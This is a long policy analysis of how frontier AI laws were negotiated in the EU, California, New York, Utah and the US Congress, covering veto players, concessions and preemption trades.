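The hardest dispute over frontier models in the original AI Act was about "foundation models", the usual name in 2023 for what the final law calls general-purpose AI models. The Council adopted its mandate in December 2022, days after ChatGPT came out, and left most of the rules on general-purpose AI to a later Commission act. Parliament's mandate of June 2023 put duties for foundation models in the law itself. By October, Spain, which held the Council Presidency, had to negotiate on a subject that the Council's mandate barely covered.

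Spain proposed tiers, with stricter rules for "high-impact" foundation models. On November 7 it added an enforcement plan, which Akin's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023) summarises. The Commission alone would investigate and enforce some of the duties, and could require developers to give it access to their models. For high-impact models, it would have to use red teams, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses. If it found a violation, it could impose sanctions or order the developer to comply.

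The EU's three largest states objected, and by November 10 French opposition, backed by Germany and Italy, had put the entire law at risk, according to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023). Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* reported the contents of a joint paper that the three governments circulated on November 18. They wanted a code of conduct instead of duties in the law. Developers would publish technical data sheets describing their models, the results of bias studies and the intended uses. Nobody would face sanctions at first, and later only for repeated breaches of the code. A Parliament official described this to Euractiv as "a declaration of war".

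The Presidency negotiated with Parliament on behalf of 27 member states. Three of them, France, Germany and Italy, were telling it publicly what they wanted to ratify. According to Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*, the Presidency told Parliament's team on November 27 that it did not intend to go beyond codes of conduct. Spain, which held the Presidency, was now defending a weaker position than the one it had proposed three weeks earlier. Parliament's negotiators would accept a code only alongside some basic duties for developers. They also wanted binding rules on cybersecurity, evaluation, testing and environmental impact for models that posed systemic risks. The meeting ended without progress.

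On December 1 the ambassadors approved a revised mandate, according to Agence Europe's *Member States approve Presidency of EU Council’s revised negotiating mandate*. Four days later Carme Artigas, the Spanish state secretary speaking for the Presidency, said, "we have enough flexibility to discuss with Parliament", as quoted in Eunews' *Spanish presidency wants to close the European AI Act trilogues today* (2023). Schelling would have advised against announcing this the day before a trilogue, because it let Parliament know that she could concede more. But Spain's term was ending that month and Parliament faced elections the following June, so appearing inflexible would also have been risky. The final trilogue began on December 6 and produced a deal late on December 8.

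| | Spain's November proposal | France, Germany and Italy | The AI Act as adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the duties are | In the law, stricter for "high-impact" models | In a code of conduct | In the law, stricter for models with systemic risk |
| Testing | The Commission must use red teams on high-impact models | Developers publish the results of bias studies | Developers must test models with systemic risk, including by attacking them; the Commission may run its own evaluations |
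| Sanctions | The Commission can impose them if it finds a violation | Only after repeated breaches of the code | Fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, from August 2026 |

The final Act kept the main safety terms as binding duties. The maker of a model with systemic risk must also assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Parliament's environmental demand was reduced to a duty to document energy use. The Commission kept the power to demand access to a model.

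The three governments still got part of what they wanted. The Act provides for a code of practice, though it supplements the legal duties instead of replacing them. The duties took effect in August 2025, a year before the Commission could fine anyone for breaking them. That resembles the grace period in the joint paper, though the delay may have had other causes. If Akin's summary is exact, one safety term also became weaker without much public argument: Spain would have required the Commission to use red teams on the most powerful models, but the final text lets the Commission decide whether to evaluate a model at all.

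### Why three large states were not enough

The Council adopts most laws by "qualified majority". At least 55 percent of the states, which means 15 of the 27, must vote in favour, and they must represent at least 65 percent of the EU's population.

On population alone, Germany, France and Italy could have stopped the AI Act. In 2023 they had about 84 million, 68 million and 59 million people respectively, a total of 211 million, or 47 percent of the EU's 448 million. The other 24 states had 53 percent, 12 points short of the 65 percent they needed to pass it.

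But a blocking minority must include at least four states. If only three refuse, the qualified majority counts as reached under the treaties, however many people the three represent. The Act would therefore have passed by 24 votes to 3. Any fourth state, even Malta with about 0.1 percent of the population, could have blocked it by voting against or abstaining, since an abstention doesn't count as a vote in favour. If Italy had changed its mind, France and Germany would have had only 34 percent of the population and would have needed at least two more states, together representing a little over 1 percent.

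The joint paper had three signatories, so their threat to block the law depended on another state, which they had not publicly named. The threat still worked on the Spanish Presidency for a while, and by November 27 Spain had retreated to codes of conduct. The Council usually looks for consensus, and a Presidency that outvotes the three largest members will need their help on other laws. The signatories could also have offered a small state something it wanted on another issue in return for its support. Nobody tested whether they had the votes to block, and the ambassadors of all 27 states approved the final text on February 2, 2024.

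The governments' stated reason was that the risks come from how people apply AI, not from the technology itself, so the law should regulate uses. They also wanted the code to follow principles that the G7 countries had just agreed. Agnès Callamard, the head of Amnesty International, urged the governments not to give in to the technology industry's claims that the law would stifle innovation.

The evidence that companies caused the objection is weaker than her statement implies. Agence Europe reports that six industry organisations, including BSA and CCIA, wrote to the negotiators on November 27 to ask for "co-regulation" and to oppose extra copyright duties. They sent the letter nine days after the joint paper, so it can't have prompted the paper. The French developer Mistral, whose advisers included Cédric O, a former French digital minister, also argued in public for regulating applications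 rather than models. France and Germany each had a young AI company that they hoped would compete with American ones, which gave them their own motive to object. The companies and the governments wanted similar things in November 2023, but it is hard to tell who persuaded whom.

### The Digital Omnibus in 2026

The second case, the Digital Omnibus on AI, mainly changed the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as AI used in hiring or border control, or as a safety component in a product. Little of it concerns frontier models, but it is useful here because the Council's notes record, step by step, how a negotiator asked for permission to concede.

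The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026, before the technical standards for meeting them were ready. Both institutions wanted to postpone them, to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. If the talks failed, the original date would stand.

Some of the other points were easy to compromise on. Parliament wanted to give developers of generative AI already on the market three months to add machine-readable marks to its output, the Council wanted six, and they settled on four.

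Annex I of the AI Act, which lists EU product safety laws, was much harder to negotiate. The Act's high-risk rules apply directly to products under the laws in Section A, such as toys, lifts and medical devices. For products under the laws in Section B, only a few of the Act's articles apply, and the EU is supposed to write AI requirements into each product's own safety law later. Parliament wanted to move everything in Section A to Section B. It argued that these industries were already heavily regulated and that a second layer of rules would duplicate the first (Caroli, 2026, *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act*).

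McNamara, one of Parliament's negotiators, had a mandate that required him to ask for AI rules to be moved into product laws, despite his doubts. In an interview reported by The Next Web (2026), he warned that the move could be "deregulatory rather than simplifying".

In the April 17 note, the Presidency told the ambassadors that the Council did not support such a radical change and that it had drafted a package of smaller concessions instead. The most important of these would let the Commission switch off particular AI Act duties where a product law already gave equal or better protection. The Presidency asked whether the ambassadors could accept the package, and which further option they might allow if Parliament refused it, from A (the least generous) to D (the most).

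| Option | April 17 | April 30 |
|---|---|---|
| A | A package of five concessions | A package of six concessions |
| B | The package, plus standards that cover the AI Act and the product laws together | The package, plus an August 2027 deadline for the Commission and one more article whose duties it could switch off |
| C | The package, plus a narrower account of which product risks make an AI system high-risk | Option B, plus a longer list of duties that the Commission could switch off |
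| D | Option C, plus the move of some laws to Section B, for example the one on machinery | The move of the machinery law to Section B |

At its April 22 meeting, Coreper gave the Presidency some flexibility and set red lines. The Presidency recorded "near unanimous opposition" to moving all or some of the laws. At the second trilogue on April 28, the Presidency added the extra steps from options B and C to the package it offered Parliament. Parliament turned it down and the trilogue failed.

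The Presidency described the failure to the ambassadors in its note of April 30, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Council of the EU, 2026), where it called its offer "very generous" and wrote that Parliament had briefly seemed "on the verge of accepting" it. Parliament blamed the Council for refusing to compromise, according to Table.Media's *AI omnibus* (2026). Neither account is neutral. The Presidency wanted more room to negotiate from the ambassadors, so it had a reason to show that it had already tried everything they allowed.

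The same note contained the second list of options. Option A now included what had been an optional extra in mid-April, and moving the machinery law had become a separate option.

Germany was asking for much the same thing. On the day of the note, German state secretary Markus Richter told a ministers' meeting in Cyprus that his government recommended moving industrial regulation out of Section A and leaving the rest there. Agence Europe's *AI omnibus*, which reported his remarks, listed Spain, Denmark, Austria, the Netherlands, Slovenia, Slovakia and Hungary among the opponents of Parliament's full proposal. Those seven have about 22 percent of the EU's population, so they could not have blocked a law on their own. The Presidency had recorded much broader opposition on April 22, but a government that opposed moving 12 laws might still accept moving one.

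The third trilogue lasted nine hours and ended in a deal on May 7. The final law, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), combines options C and D from the April 30 list. It moves the machinery law to Section B, lets the Commission switch off the longer list of duties for products that stay in Section A, and sets the August 2027 deadline. The law includes five of the six concessions in the package. It omits the one stating that companies need not look for risks that a system plainly does not pose.

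The Council therefore gave up something its ambassadors had almost unanimously opposed 15 days earlier. Parliament got much less than it had asked for. Kokalari said Parliament had wanted to move 12 laws and that the Council "has only accepted the machinery regulation", according to Agence Europe's *EU Council and European Parliament reach agreement to simplify AI rules*. The trade group DIGITALEUROPE, in *AI omnibus* (2026), welcomed the machinery change but complained that the agreement did not do the same for medical devices.

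Parliament's refusal on April 28 probably helped, since the Presidency would hardly have asked Coreper for more room to negotiate if Parliament had accepted its first offer. But the refusal doesn't explain why the Council agreed to move machinery but not medical devices. Germany's position might explain the difference. Putnam and Schoppa found that foreign pressure worked best where part of the other side already wanted the change, and the Council gave way on the one law that Germany, its largest member, was asking it to move. Kokalari denied that this was a concession to Germany alone, saying that many European companies had complained about the machinery rules. Germany had hoped for more but planned to approve the deal in Coreper, according to Table.Media's *AI Omnibus* (2026).

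Moving the machinery law need not lower safety, because the Commission must write equivalent AI requirements into it, to apply by August 2028. The protection now depends on the Commission doing that properly and on time.

The final law also differs from the Presidency's April drafts in who can check the Commission when it switches off duties in Section A. The drafts would have had the Commission use "implementing acts", which a committee of national officials oversees. The law instead requires "delegated acts", which either Parliament or the Council can veto, so Parliament gained a veto over each exemption the Commission writes. The Council's press release on the deal still mentioned implementing acts, but Agence Europe's source was already talking about delegated acts when the deal was announced. The negotiators therefore probably agreed on the change themselves, rather than the lawyers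 making it afterwards.

### The AI Office's powers

The most important part of the Omnibus for frontier developers concerns the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose models. The Commission already had sole responsibility for the models, but it was unsettled who should supervise a system, such as a chatbot, built by the same company as its underlying model.

The Commission proposed giving the AI Office exclusive power over these systems, and the Council's mandate kept that. Parliament wanted national authorities to be able to step in where the AI Office did not act. On April 17 the Presidency asked the ambassadors whether they could accept Parliament's approach. The Presidency says it obtained flexibility on all five open topics, including this one, but the April 30 note does not specify how much.

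The AI Office's power is still exclusive in the final law, and it now also covers cases where the model and the system come from different companies in the same corporate group. National authorities keep some areas, including critical infrastructure, courts, and certain systems that police, border agencies and banks provide. If a national authority suspects that a developer has broken the rules on a system under the AI Office's control, it can send the office a reasoned request. The office then has four months to announce that it will act or explain why it won't.

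So the Presidency had some permission to concede the AI Office's exclusive power, but kept it. Parliament may have cared more about machinery, but neither note records a trade between the two issues. As a result, a frontier developer has a single European supervisor for most of its own products. The law requires "adequate resources" for the AI Office, subject to the EU's budget procedure. If the office has too few staff to investigate a chatbot whose maker also trained the model, a national authority can ask it to act but cannot take over the case.

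## What can a governor demand before signing a frontier AI bill?

After both chambers of an American state legislature pass a bill, the governor can sign or veto it. In California and New York, overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, and legislators almost never try. California's legislature last overrode a veto more than forty years ago. Bragg and Mellins (2024) report in *How the Governor Upends Bills Before Signing Them* that New York Democrats had enough seats to override vetoes for three sessions in a row but never did so. Richard Gottfried, who spent 52 years in the State Assembly, called an override "the nuclear option" and told them that governors have "bigger bombs".

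The governor is a principal because a bill normally needs her consent, even if her office had no part in drafting it, which is often the case. A New York state senator told Bragg and Mellins that legislators and the governor's staff discuss bills very little during the session. The bill's author has to guess what the governor will accept while people who have no power to sign the bill ask for amendments.

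Suppose a bill's author values a version that bans the release of dangerous models at 10 points, the same bill without the ban at 6, and no law at 0. She thinks the governor has a 40 percent chance of signing the stronger bill, so its expected value is 4 points. Dropping the ban makes sense only if it raises the chance of a signature above two thirds, because two thirds of 6 is 4. If the governor's lawyer asks her to drop it, she might reasonably expect the chance to rise that far. If a company asks, she also has to guess how much the governor and the other legislators care about the company's opinion.

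### California's veto and the second attempt

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, faced this choice in 2024 with SB 1047. His bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down completely, and hire an outside auditor every year. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties.

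In a July 2024 letter, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, took the position "support if amended", a standard Sacramento label for conditional support. It wanted Wiener to drop a proposed state agency for frontier models and limit the state's power to penalise developers before any harm occurred. Wiener accepted much of this in August and also removed criminal penalties for lying to the state about safety plans. He kept the annual audits. He also kept a requirement, which Anthropic had wanted to delete, that cloud companies identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

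Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that the company was not certain. The letter was not a formal endorsement. OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed the bill, as did several California Democrats in Congress.

The legislature passed SB 1047 at the end of August, and Newsom vetoed it on September 29. In his veto message, he objected that the bill selected models by their cost and size and ignored how people would use them. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous and that the law could give the public "a false sense of security". Wiener had met most of Anthropic's conditions, but the company had not asked him to change how the bill selected models, so those concessions did not answer Newsom's objection. Newsom had never indicated that Anthropic spoke for him, and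 Wiener still had no information about the governor's own conditions.

Newsom's stated objection may not have been the decisive one. A year later he signed SB 53, Wiener's second attempt, which kept the threshold of 10^26 operations but substantially changed the duties.

Newsom had helped bring about that second bill. When he vetoed SB 1047, he announced that he would take advice from a group of experts, including the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. The group's final report, in June 2025, recommended more transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protections and outside assessment of models, but did not endorse any bill. Until then, SB 53 had mostly covered whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. In July, Wiener added requirements for published risk frameworks and incident reports, and said the changes followed the group's advice.

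The experts could not commit Newsom to signing anything. But he had picked them, so rejecting a bill built on their recommendations would have been awkward. Their report was also the best public evidence Wiener had of what the governor might approve, much better than a developer's letter.

SB 53 kept SB 1047's published safety plan, incident reports, whistleblower protection and public computing cluster. It dropped the ban on risky releases, the shutdown requirement and the duty on cloud companies, and it lengthened the deadline for reporting an incident from 72 hours to 15 days. The July version would have required outside audits from 2030. Wiener removed that requirement shortly before the final votes in September, although the governor's experts had favoured outside assessment. Anthropic endorsed the bill that month. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still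 got some wins* (2025) attributes significant changes in SB 53 to pressure from AI developers.

### New York's promise to amend

New York governors can also use a chapter amendment, in which the governor signs a bill because legislative leaders have promised to pass a second bill that changes it. Reinvent Albany's *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About “Chapter Amendments”* (2023), a guide by a group that campaigns for open government, gives an invented example. The legislature passes a bill that cuts the limit on campaign contributions from $18,000 to $2,000. The governor dislikes the bill but doesn't want to be seen vetoing it, so she signs it in return for a promise of a later bill that sets the limit at $12,000.

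The governor, the Assembly and the Senate must all agree to such a deal. The talks are private and usually involve the leaders of both chambers, the bill's sponsors and their staffs. Bragg and Mellins found that Governor Kathy Hochul had amended about one in seven of the bills sent to her, twice her predecessor's rate, and vetoed about one in eight. Her office has asked the legislature to deliver sensitive bills in December, when few voters are paying attention and little time remains to bargain.

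Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores sponsored the RAISE Act, New York's frontier AI bill. Both chambers passed it on June 12, 2025, but it reached Governor Hochul only in December (Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI*). According to City & State, she opened the talks with a complete rewrite that copied SB 53 almost word for word. She treated it as her best offer, the sponsors refused it, and the talks appeared stuck.

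They reached a deal in time for Hochul to sign on December 19. In her approval message, she complained that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The table compares the bill the legislature passed, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), with its replacement, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). All three parties had to accept every change, so the last column names the side that conceded.

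| | RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | California's SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended | Who gave way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with the main duties | Over $100 million spent on computing power to train frontier models | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Over $500 million in annual revenue | The sponsors |
| Release | Banned if it would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban | No ban | The sponsors |
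| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | Hochul |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Mostly the sponsors |
| Overseeing office | Attorney general and the homeland security division | Attorney general and the Office of Emergency Services | Attorney general and a new office in the Department of Financial Services | Hochul, compared with her first offer |

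Like the June federal draft, New York's amended text reserves its main duties for developers with high revenue. A laboratory that spends heavily but earns little would still have to report incidents and publish some basic facts about its models. However, the civil penalty clause covers only developers above the revenue threshold, so the state could not use it to fine a laboratory below the threshold for failing to report or publish.

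The sponsors kept their 72-hour deadline, but it now applies to fewer events. Under the June text, a developer would have had to report the theft of a model's weights if the theft gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Under the amended text, theft has to be reported only if it results in death or bodily injury, and the same limit applies when a developer loses control of a model. If a foreign spy copied a model's weights and nobody got hurt, the developer would not have to tell the state. This narrower definition came with the California wording, and City & State's account of the bargaining does not mention it.

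The amended law is stronger than the June text in a few places. The new office can write regulations and consider additional reporting requirements. Large developers must file a disclosure statement with the office every two years and pay for the office itself. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, neither earlier versions of the bill nor the California law contained that charge. If large developers assess the catastrophic risk from using their models in-house, they must send the office summaries of those assessments every three months, unless it agrees to another schedule. The governor also gains some control, since she nominates the head of the department that houses the office.

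### What the promise was worth

Hochul's signature made the June text law, including the release ban and the $30 million penalty. Davis Polk, a law firm, describes passage of the amendments as a condition of her approval, but the condition was political. As Reinvent Albany understands it, a chapter amendment rests on an informal agreement that binds nobody legally, and the original bill remains the law until the governor signs the amending bill.

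If the legislature had broken its promise, Hochul could not have taken back her signature. She could not have ordered the state to ignore the law either, because New Yorkers elect the attorney general separately. She would have needed the same legislators to pass a new bill. During those months she was as exposed to a broken promise as West Germany and Japan had been after the Bonn summit.

The legislature moved slowly enough that the June text briefly took effect before it was amended. Gounardes introduced the second bill on January 8, 2026, and the two chambers passed it on January 28 and March 11, according to LegiPlex, a legislative tracker. Hochul signed it on March 27. The June text was due to take effect 90 days after her first signature, and Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* records that it did so on March 19. The ban on unreasonably risky releases was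 therefore in force in New York for eight days, until the amendment moved the start date to January 1, 2027.

Legislators had good reasons to keep their promises. Reinvent Albany knows of no chapter amendment that the legislature or a governor has ever blocked. When Democrats took control of the State Senate in 2019, they passed six chapter amendments that the previous Republican majority had agreed to, though nearly everyone had supported the original bills. A sponsor who broke a promise to Hochul would also have needed her signature on his next bill. Because one bill in seven depended on such a promise, the legislature could have lost far more from a single breach than it gained on AI.

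### Utah's letter from Washington

In January 2026, Doug Fiefia, a Republican member of Utah's House of Representatives, proposed a bill that was less demanding of developers than the RAISE Act had been. HB 286 would have required the largest developers to publish plans for public safety and child protection, report incidents and not retaliate against whistleblowers. A House committee voted 8–0 in favor, with two members absent or not voting (Utah House of Representatives, 2026).

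The White House sent its letter on February 12. The full text, in the White House's *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), is one sentence that calls the bill "unfixable" and contrary to the administration's AI agenda, and gives no legal argument.

The letter went to the state Senate's majority leader, but the bill never left the House. Broadband Breakfast reports that it died in the Senate, but two legislative trackers contradict this. PRIA's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* shows that the House "circled" the bill, setting it aside without a vote, on February 5, and BillTrack50 lists it among the bills not passed, ending in the House on March 6. Utah Public Radio's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026) reports that the House majority leader, Casey Snider, moved to circle the bill a few days after the letter. PRIA's dates put the circling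 a week before the letter, and KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026) agrees that the bill had been stuck since early February.

So the letter can't explain why the House first set the bill aside, although it may explain why nobody brought it back. The White House might also have influenced the initial decision. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on February 15 that officials had urged Fiefia several times over the previous two weeks to drop the bill. Those conversations could have started before February 5, but nobody has published their dates.

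The White House had no authority over HB 286, and Congress had passed no law that would have preempted it. The Supreme Court held in *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018) that even Congress cannot prohibit a state legislature from passing a law. In December 2025 President Trump had ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026) notes that the order applies to laws, and HB 286 was still a bill.

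The letter could work anyway because a few leaders decide which bills get a vote. Mike Schultz, the Republican Speaker of the Utah House, said he understood the administration's concerns about states legislating on national security and promised to keep studying the bill, according to Route Fifty's *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations advance* (2026). The White House therefore did not have to persuade a majority of the Utah House, and no member had to vote publicly against child protection in an election year. Melissa McKay, of a Utah child-safety group that supported the bill, told Axios that the letter "created enough confusion and conflicting opinions to doom it".

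Leaders may also have feared that passing the bill would expose Utah to the December order, which threatened lawsuits and told federal officials to withhold some broadband money from states with AI laws those officials considered too burdensome. No Utah leader has publicly given that as a reason, and party loyalty alone might explain their actions.

Schultz could block the bill just as a governor can, and with less publicity. Florida's Senate passed an AI bill that Governor Ron DeSantis supported, but House Speaker Daniel Perez refused to bring it up and told reporters that he shared the White House's view. Utah Governor Spencer Cox said states should regulate AI, but he never had to decide on HB 286 and might not have signed it. His strongest words were about sexualised chatbots for children, and he suggested that developing models to compete with China was a different matter.

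Fiefia had no useful concession to make. Axios' source said that the White House had offered no changes that would make HB 286 acceptable, and that a White House official had said nothing Fiefia could do would make him happy. Hochul, by contrast, had sent the RAISE Act's sponsors a text they could negotiate over. House leaders supported a separate Fiefia bill on companion chatbots, which cleared the House in February. According to Route Fifty, Republican leaders objected to states regulating how companies develop AI. Fiefia said that HB 286 did not do this, but the bill still failed.

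The fight seems to have done him little harm with voters at home. In June he beat a sitting state senator in a Republican primary with 69.5 percent of the vote, Broadband Breakfast reports, though voters had many other things to judge him on.

### Surrender, or the strongest law available?

The critics' case is strongest in New York. The sponsors gave up the release ban, the only safety provision that would have directly stopped a company from releasing a dangerous model. Tech:NYC (2025), an industry group, welcomed the alignment with California's law. Passing a weak law can also make a stronger one harder to win later, because the signing ceremony uses up public attention. In 2023, Hochul's office removed a public database from a bill on anonymous company ownership. Reinvent Albany, which had supported the bill, said it would have preferred a veto, so that the public could see what had happened.

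A concession in one state can also spread to others. Wiener agreed to SB 53's terms with Newsom's signature in mind, and three months later Hochul made those terms her opening offer to New York legislators, who had already passed a stronger bill.

Gounardes called the result "the strongest law in the country". Bores said they had moved the bill beyond SB 53, which some in the industry had wanted to treat as a ceiling. Their best argument for accepting Hochul's changes is that she might have vetoed the bill if they had refused. She twice proposed sweeping late changes to the Grieving Families Act, a bill on compensation for wrongful deaths, and then declined to negotiate further. Both times the legislature refused the changes and she vetoed the bill. In California, Wiener sent the governor a bill with a release ban and got no law that year.

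The second reading is more convincing for the release ban, since one governor vetoed a bill containing it and another insisted on removing it. But this doesn't show that every other concession was necessary. Hochul later accepted the 72-hour deadline and the new office, so her "best offer" was not her limit. The sponsors gained by refusing her first text. If they had held out longer, they might have gained more or lost the bill.

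It is harder to argue that dropping outside audits was necessary to win a governor's signature. In his veto message on SB 1047, Newsom criticized how the bill selected models and did not single out its audits. Wiener then took audits out of SB 53 before Newsom had to decide on them. In New York, MultiState reports, an amendment removed audits from the RAISE Act before the bill reached Hochul.

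## Who can commit Congress to a trade over state AI laws?

The AI industry would rather follow one national rule than a different one in each state. Supporters of regulation want federal duties, such as outside audits and incident reports, which no federal statute imposes yet. Congress could give each side part of what it wants by imposing these duties and overriding state AI laws. Lawmakers and the White House have proposed several versions of this trade, but none has become law.

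CCIA, the trade association that Matt Schruers heads, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. Its chief economist estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly in extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast notes that the estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions. The bill count is more reliable, but it covers AI bills of every kind. The frontier safety laws that the federal sponsors want to displace come only from California, New York and Illinois.

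### Whose agreement a deal needs

No single person can make this trade for Congress. A bill normally needs a committee vote first, and the committee's chair decides whether to hold one. The Speaker of the House and the Senate majority leader largely control which bills reach the floor. The bill then usually needs 60 votes in the Senate, passage by both chambers and the president's signature.

| Whose agreement | Until January 3, 2027 | After that |
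|---|---|---|
| Speaker of the House | Mike Johnson, Republican | Probably Hakeem Jeffries, Democrat |
| Senate majority leader | John Thune, Republican | Probably Chuck Schumer, Democrat |
| Chair of the Senate Commerce Committee | Ted Cruz, Republican | A Democrat, probably Maria Cantwell |
| 60 senators | The Republicans need some Democrats | The 56 Democrats need at least 4 Republicans |
| The president | Donald Trump | Donald Trump |

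Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, who wrote the best-known version of the trade, hold none of these positions. Obernolte chairs the House Republican Policy Committee, which gives his views some weight, but neither his party nor Trahan's voted to give them a mandate to negotiate. Their agreement on a bill commits only their own two votes out of 435 in the House, and either of them can still change their mind.

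In *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, Jung (2026) argues that displacing state AI laws will take a bipartisan compromise, even with all three branches of the federal government involved. Republicans tried to displace those laws in 2025 without such a compromise.

### The moratorium of 2025

Republicans in Congress used budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass some budget bills by a simple majority. On May 22, 2025, the House passed a large tax and spending bill by 215 votes to 214. One clause would have stopped states from enforcing most AI regulations for ten years without creating any federal safety duties in return. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who had voted for the bill, later said she had not known about the clause and would have voted no if she had.

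In the Senate, Cruz rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal broadband money, because reconciliation bills may contain only provisions that affect the budget. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, still objected because the moratorium threatened her state's law protecting musicians from AI imitations of their voices.

On June 29 Cruz and Blackburn agreed on a compromise, a five-year moratorium that would spare state laws on child safety and on people's names, images and voices, as long as those laws did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Blackburn withdrew from the deal the next evening. She said the wording was not acceptable to the people who most needed these protections, and that Congress should pass laws such as the Kids Online Safety Act before blocking state laws. Early on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

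Cruz needed more than Blackburn's consent. Republicans held 53 Senate seats, so four of them could remove the clause if all 47 members on the Democratic side joined them. Josh Hawley of Missouri had already said he would try to strip it. Seventeen Republican governors had written to congressional leaders against it, and 40 attorneys general from both parties had opposed the House version in May. The deal took power from these state officials and offered them nothing. The child-safety groups and musicians whose approval Blackburn wanted had not agreed to the exception either. Its clause about burdens would have given companies a way to challenge the laws the exception was supposed to spare.

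Putnam's distinction between voluntary and involuntary defection is hard to apply here. Blackburn was free to keep her word, but her statement suggests she had misjudged what the people she spoke for would accept.

Opposition to preemption was weaker than the lopsided vote suggests. Cruz voted to remove the moratorium because it was clearly going to lose and few senators wanted to be on record defending it. Its supporters tried again within months, in the annual defence bill. On November 26, Rep. Matsui's office (2025) published a letter opposing that attempt, addressed to Johnson, Thune, Jeffries and Schumer, the four party leaders who could most easily have put the clause in or kept it out. The second attempt also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), and in December Trump signed the executive order that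 threatened states with lawsuits and the loss of broadband money.

### Two offers in June 2026

By the following June, two groups were offering Congress different things in exchange for preemption. *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026), citing Axios, describes talks between the White House and key senators over a three-year block on state AI regulation. In return, Congress would pass the Kids Online Safety Act, a federal age-verification requirement, and the NO FAKES Act, which would give people rights over digital copies of their voice and likeness. Blackburn was leading the drafting.

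The offer closely matched the objections she had raised a year earlier. But, as in 2025, she could not commit the rest of the Senate, and free-speech groups opposed the package. The trade was also odd for frontier safety, because none of the three measures would require a developer to submit to an audit or report a loss of control. Someone who wanted those requirements would have given up the state laws that contained them in exchange for protections for children and musicians.

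Obernolte and Trahan's discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, appeared on June 4 and came closer to a trade. States would lose the power to regulate the development of AI models but could still regulate how AI is used. The largest developers would have to hire licensed auditors every six months. Both the audit duty and the broadest limits on states would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The shared expiry date would give each side some protection against losing its half of the trade while the other side kept its half permanently.

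Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) noted that the text makes no distinction between federalizing those laws and preempting them. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but said that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". Before the draft came out, ARI had appealed to the voters who could remove Trahan, with an advertising campaign in Massachusetts urging her to oppose a ban on state laws. Industry groups also opposed the draft, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026), so companies were not united behind it either.

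In their June 16 letter, the 203 state lawmakers warned that "the tech industry will almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court". Suppose, for example, that a state forbids chatbots to encourage self-harm. That looks like a rule about use, but a company could argue that it regulates development, because the company can comply only by training its model differently. The company might lose, but the state would have to spend years defending the law. The signers have no vote in Congress, but some were Republicans, including Doug Fiefia of Utah, which made it harder to dismiss the letter as a Democratic complaint about the White House.

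### The narrower bill

Saxena reports that a bill covering everything in the draft could have gone to as many as eight House committees. A chair in any of them might have delayed it. The sponsors split up the draft, and on July 23 three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the frontier provisions as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925.

In the July bill, the sponsors barred state rules on fewer subjects than in the June draft, but made the bar permanent. According to Keith, Fiefia was still attacking a three-year preemption clause on December 1, which matches the June draft rather than the July bill.

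ARI objects that the bar on state rules would apply long before licensed verifiers were ready. The same objection applies to other duties. Large developers would not have to publish a risk framework or undergo their first annual audit until at least a year after enactment. If the bill displaced existing state laws at once, a developer could go for months with no state or federal duty to publish its framework.

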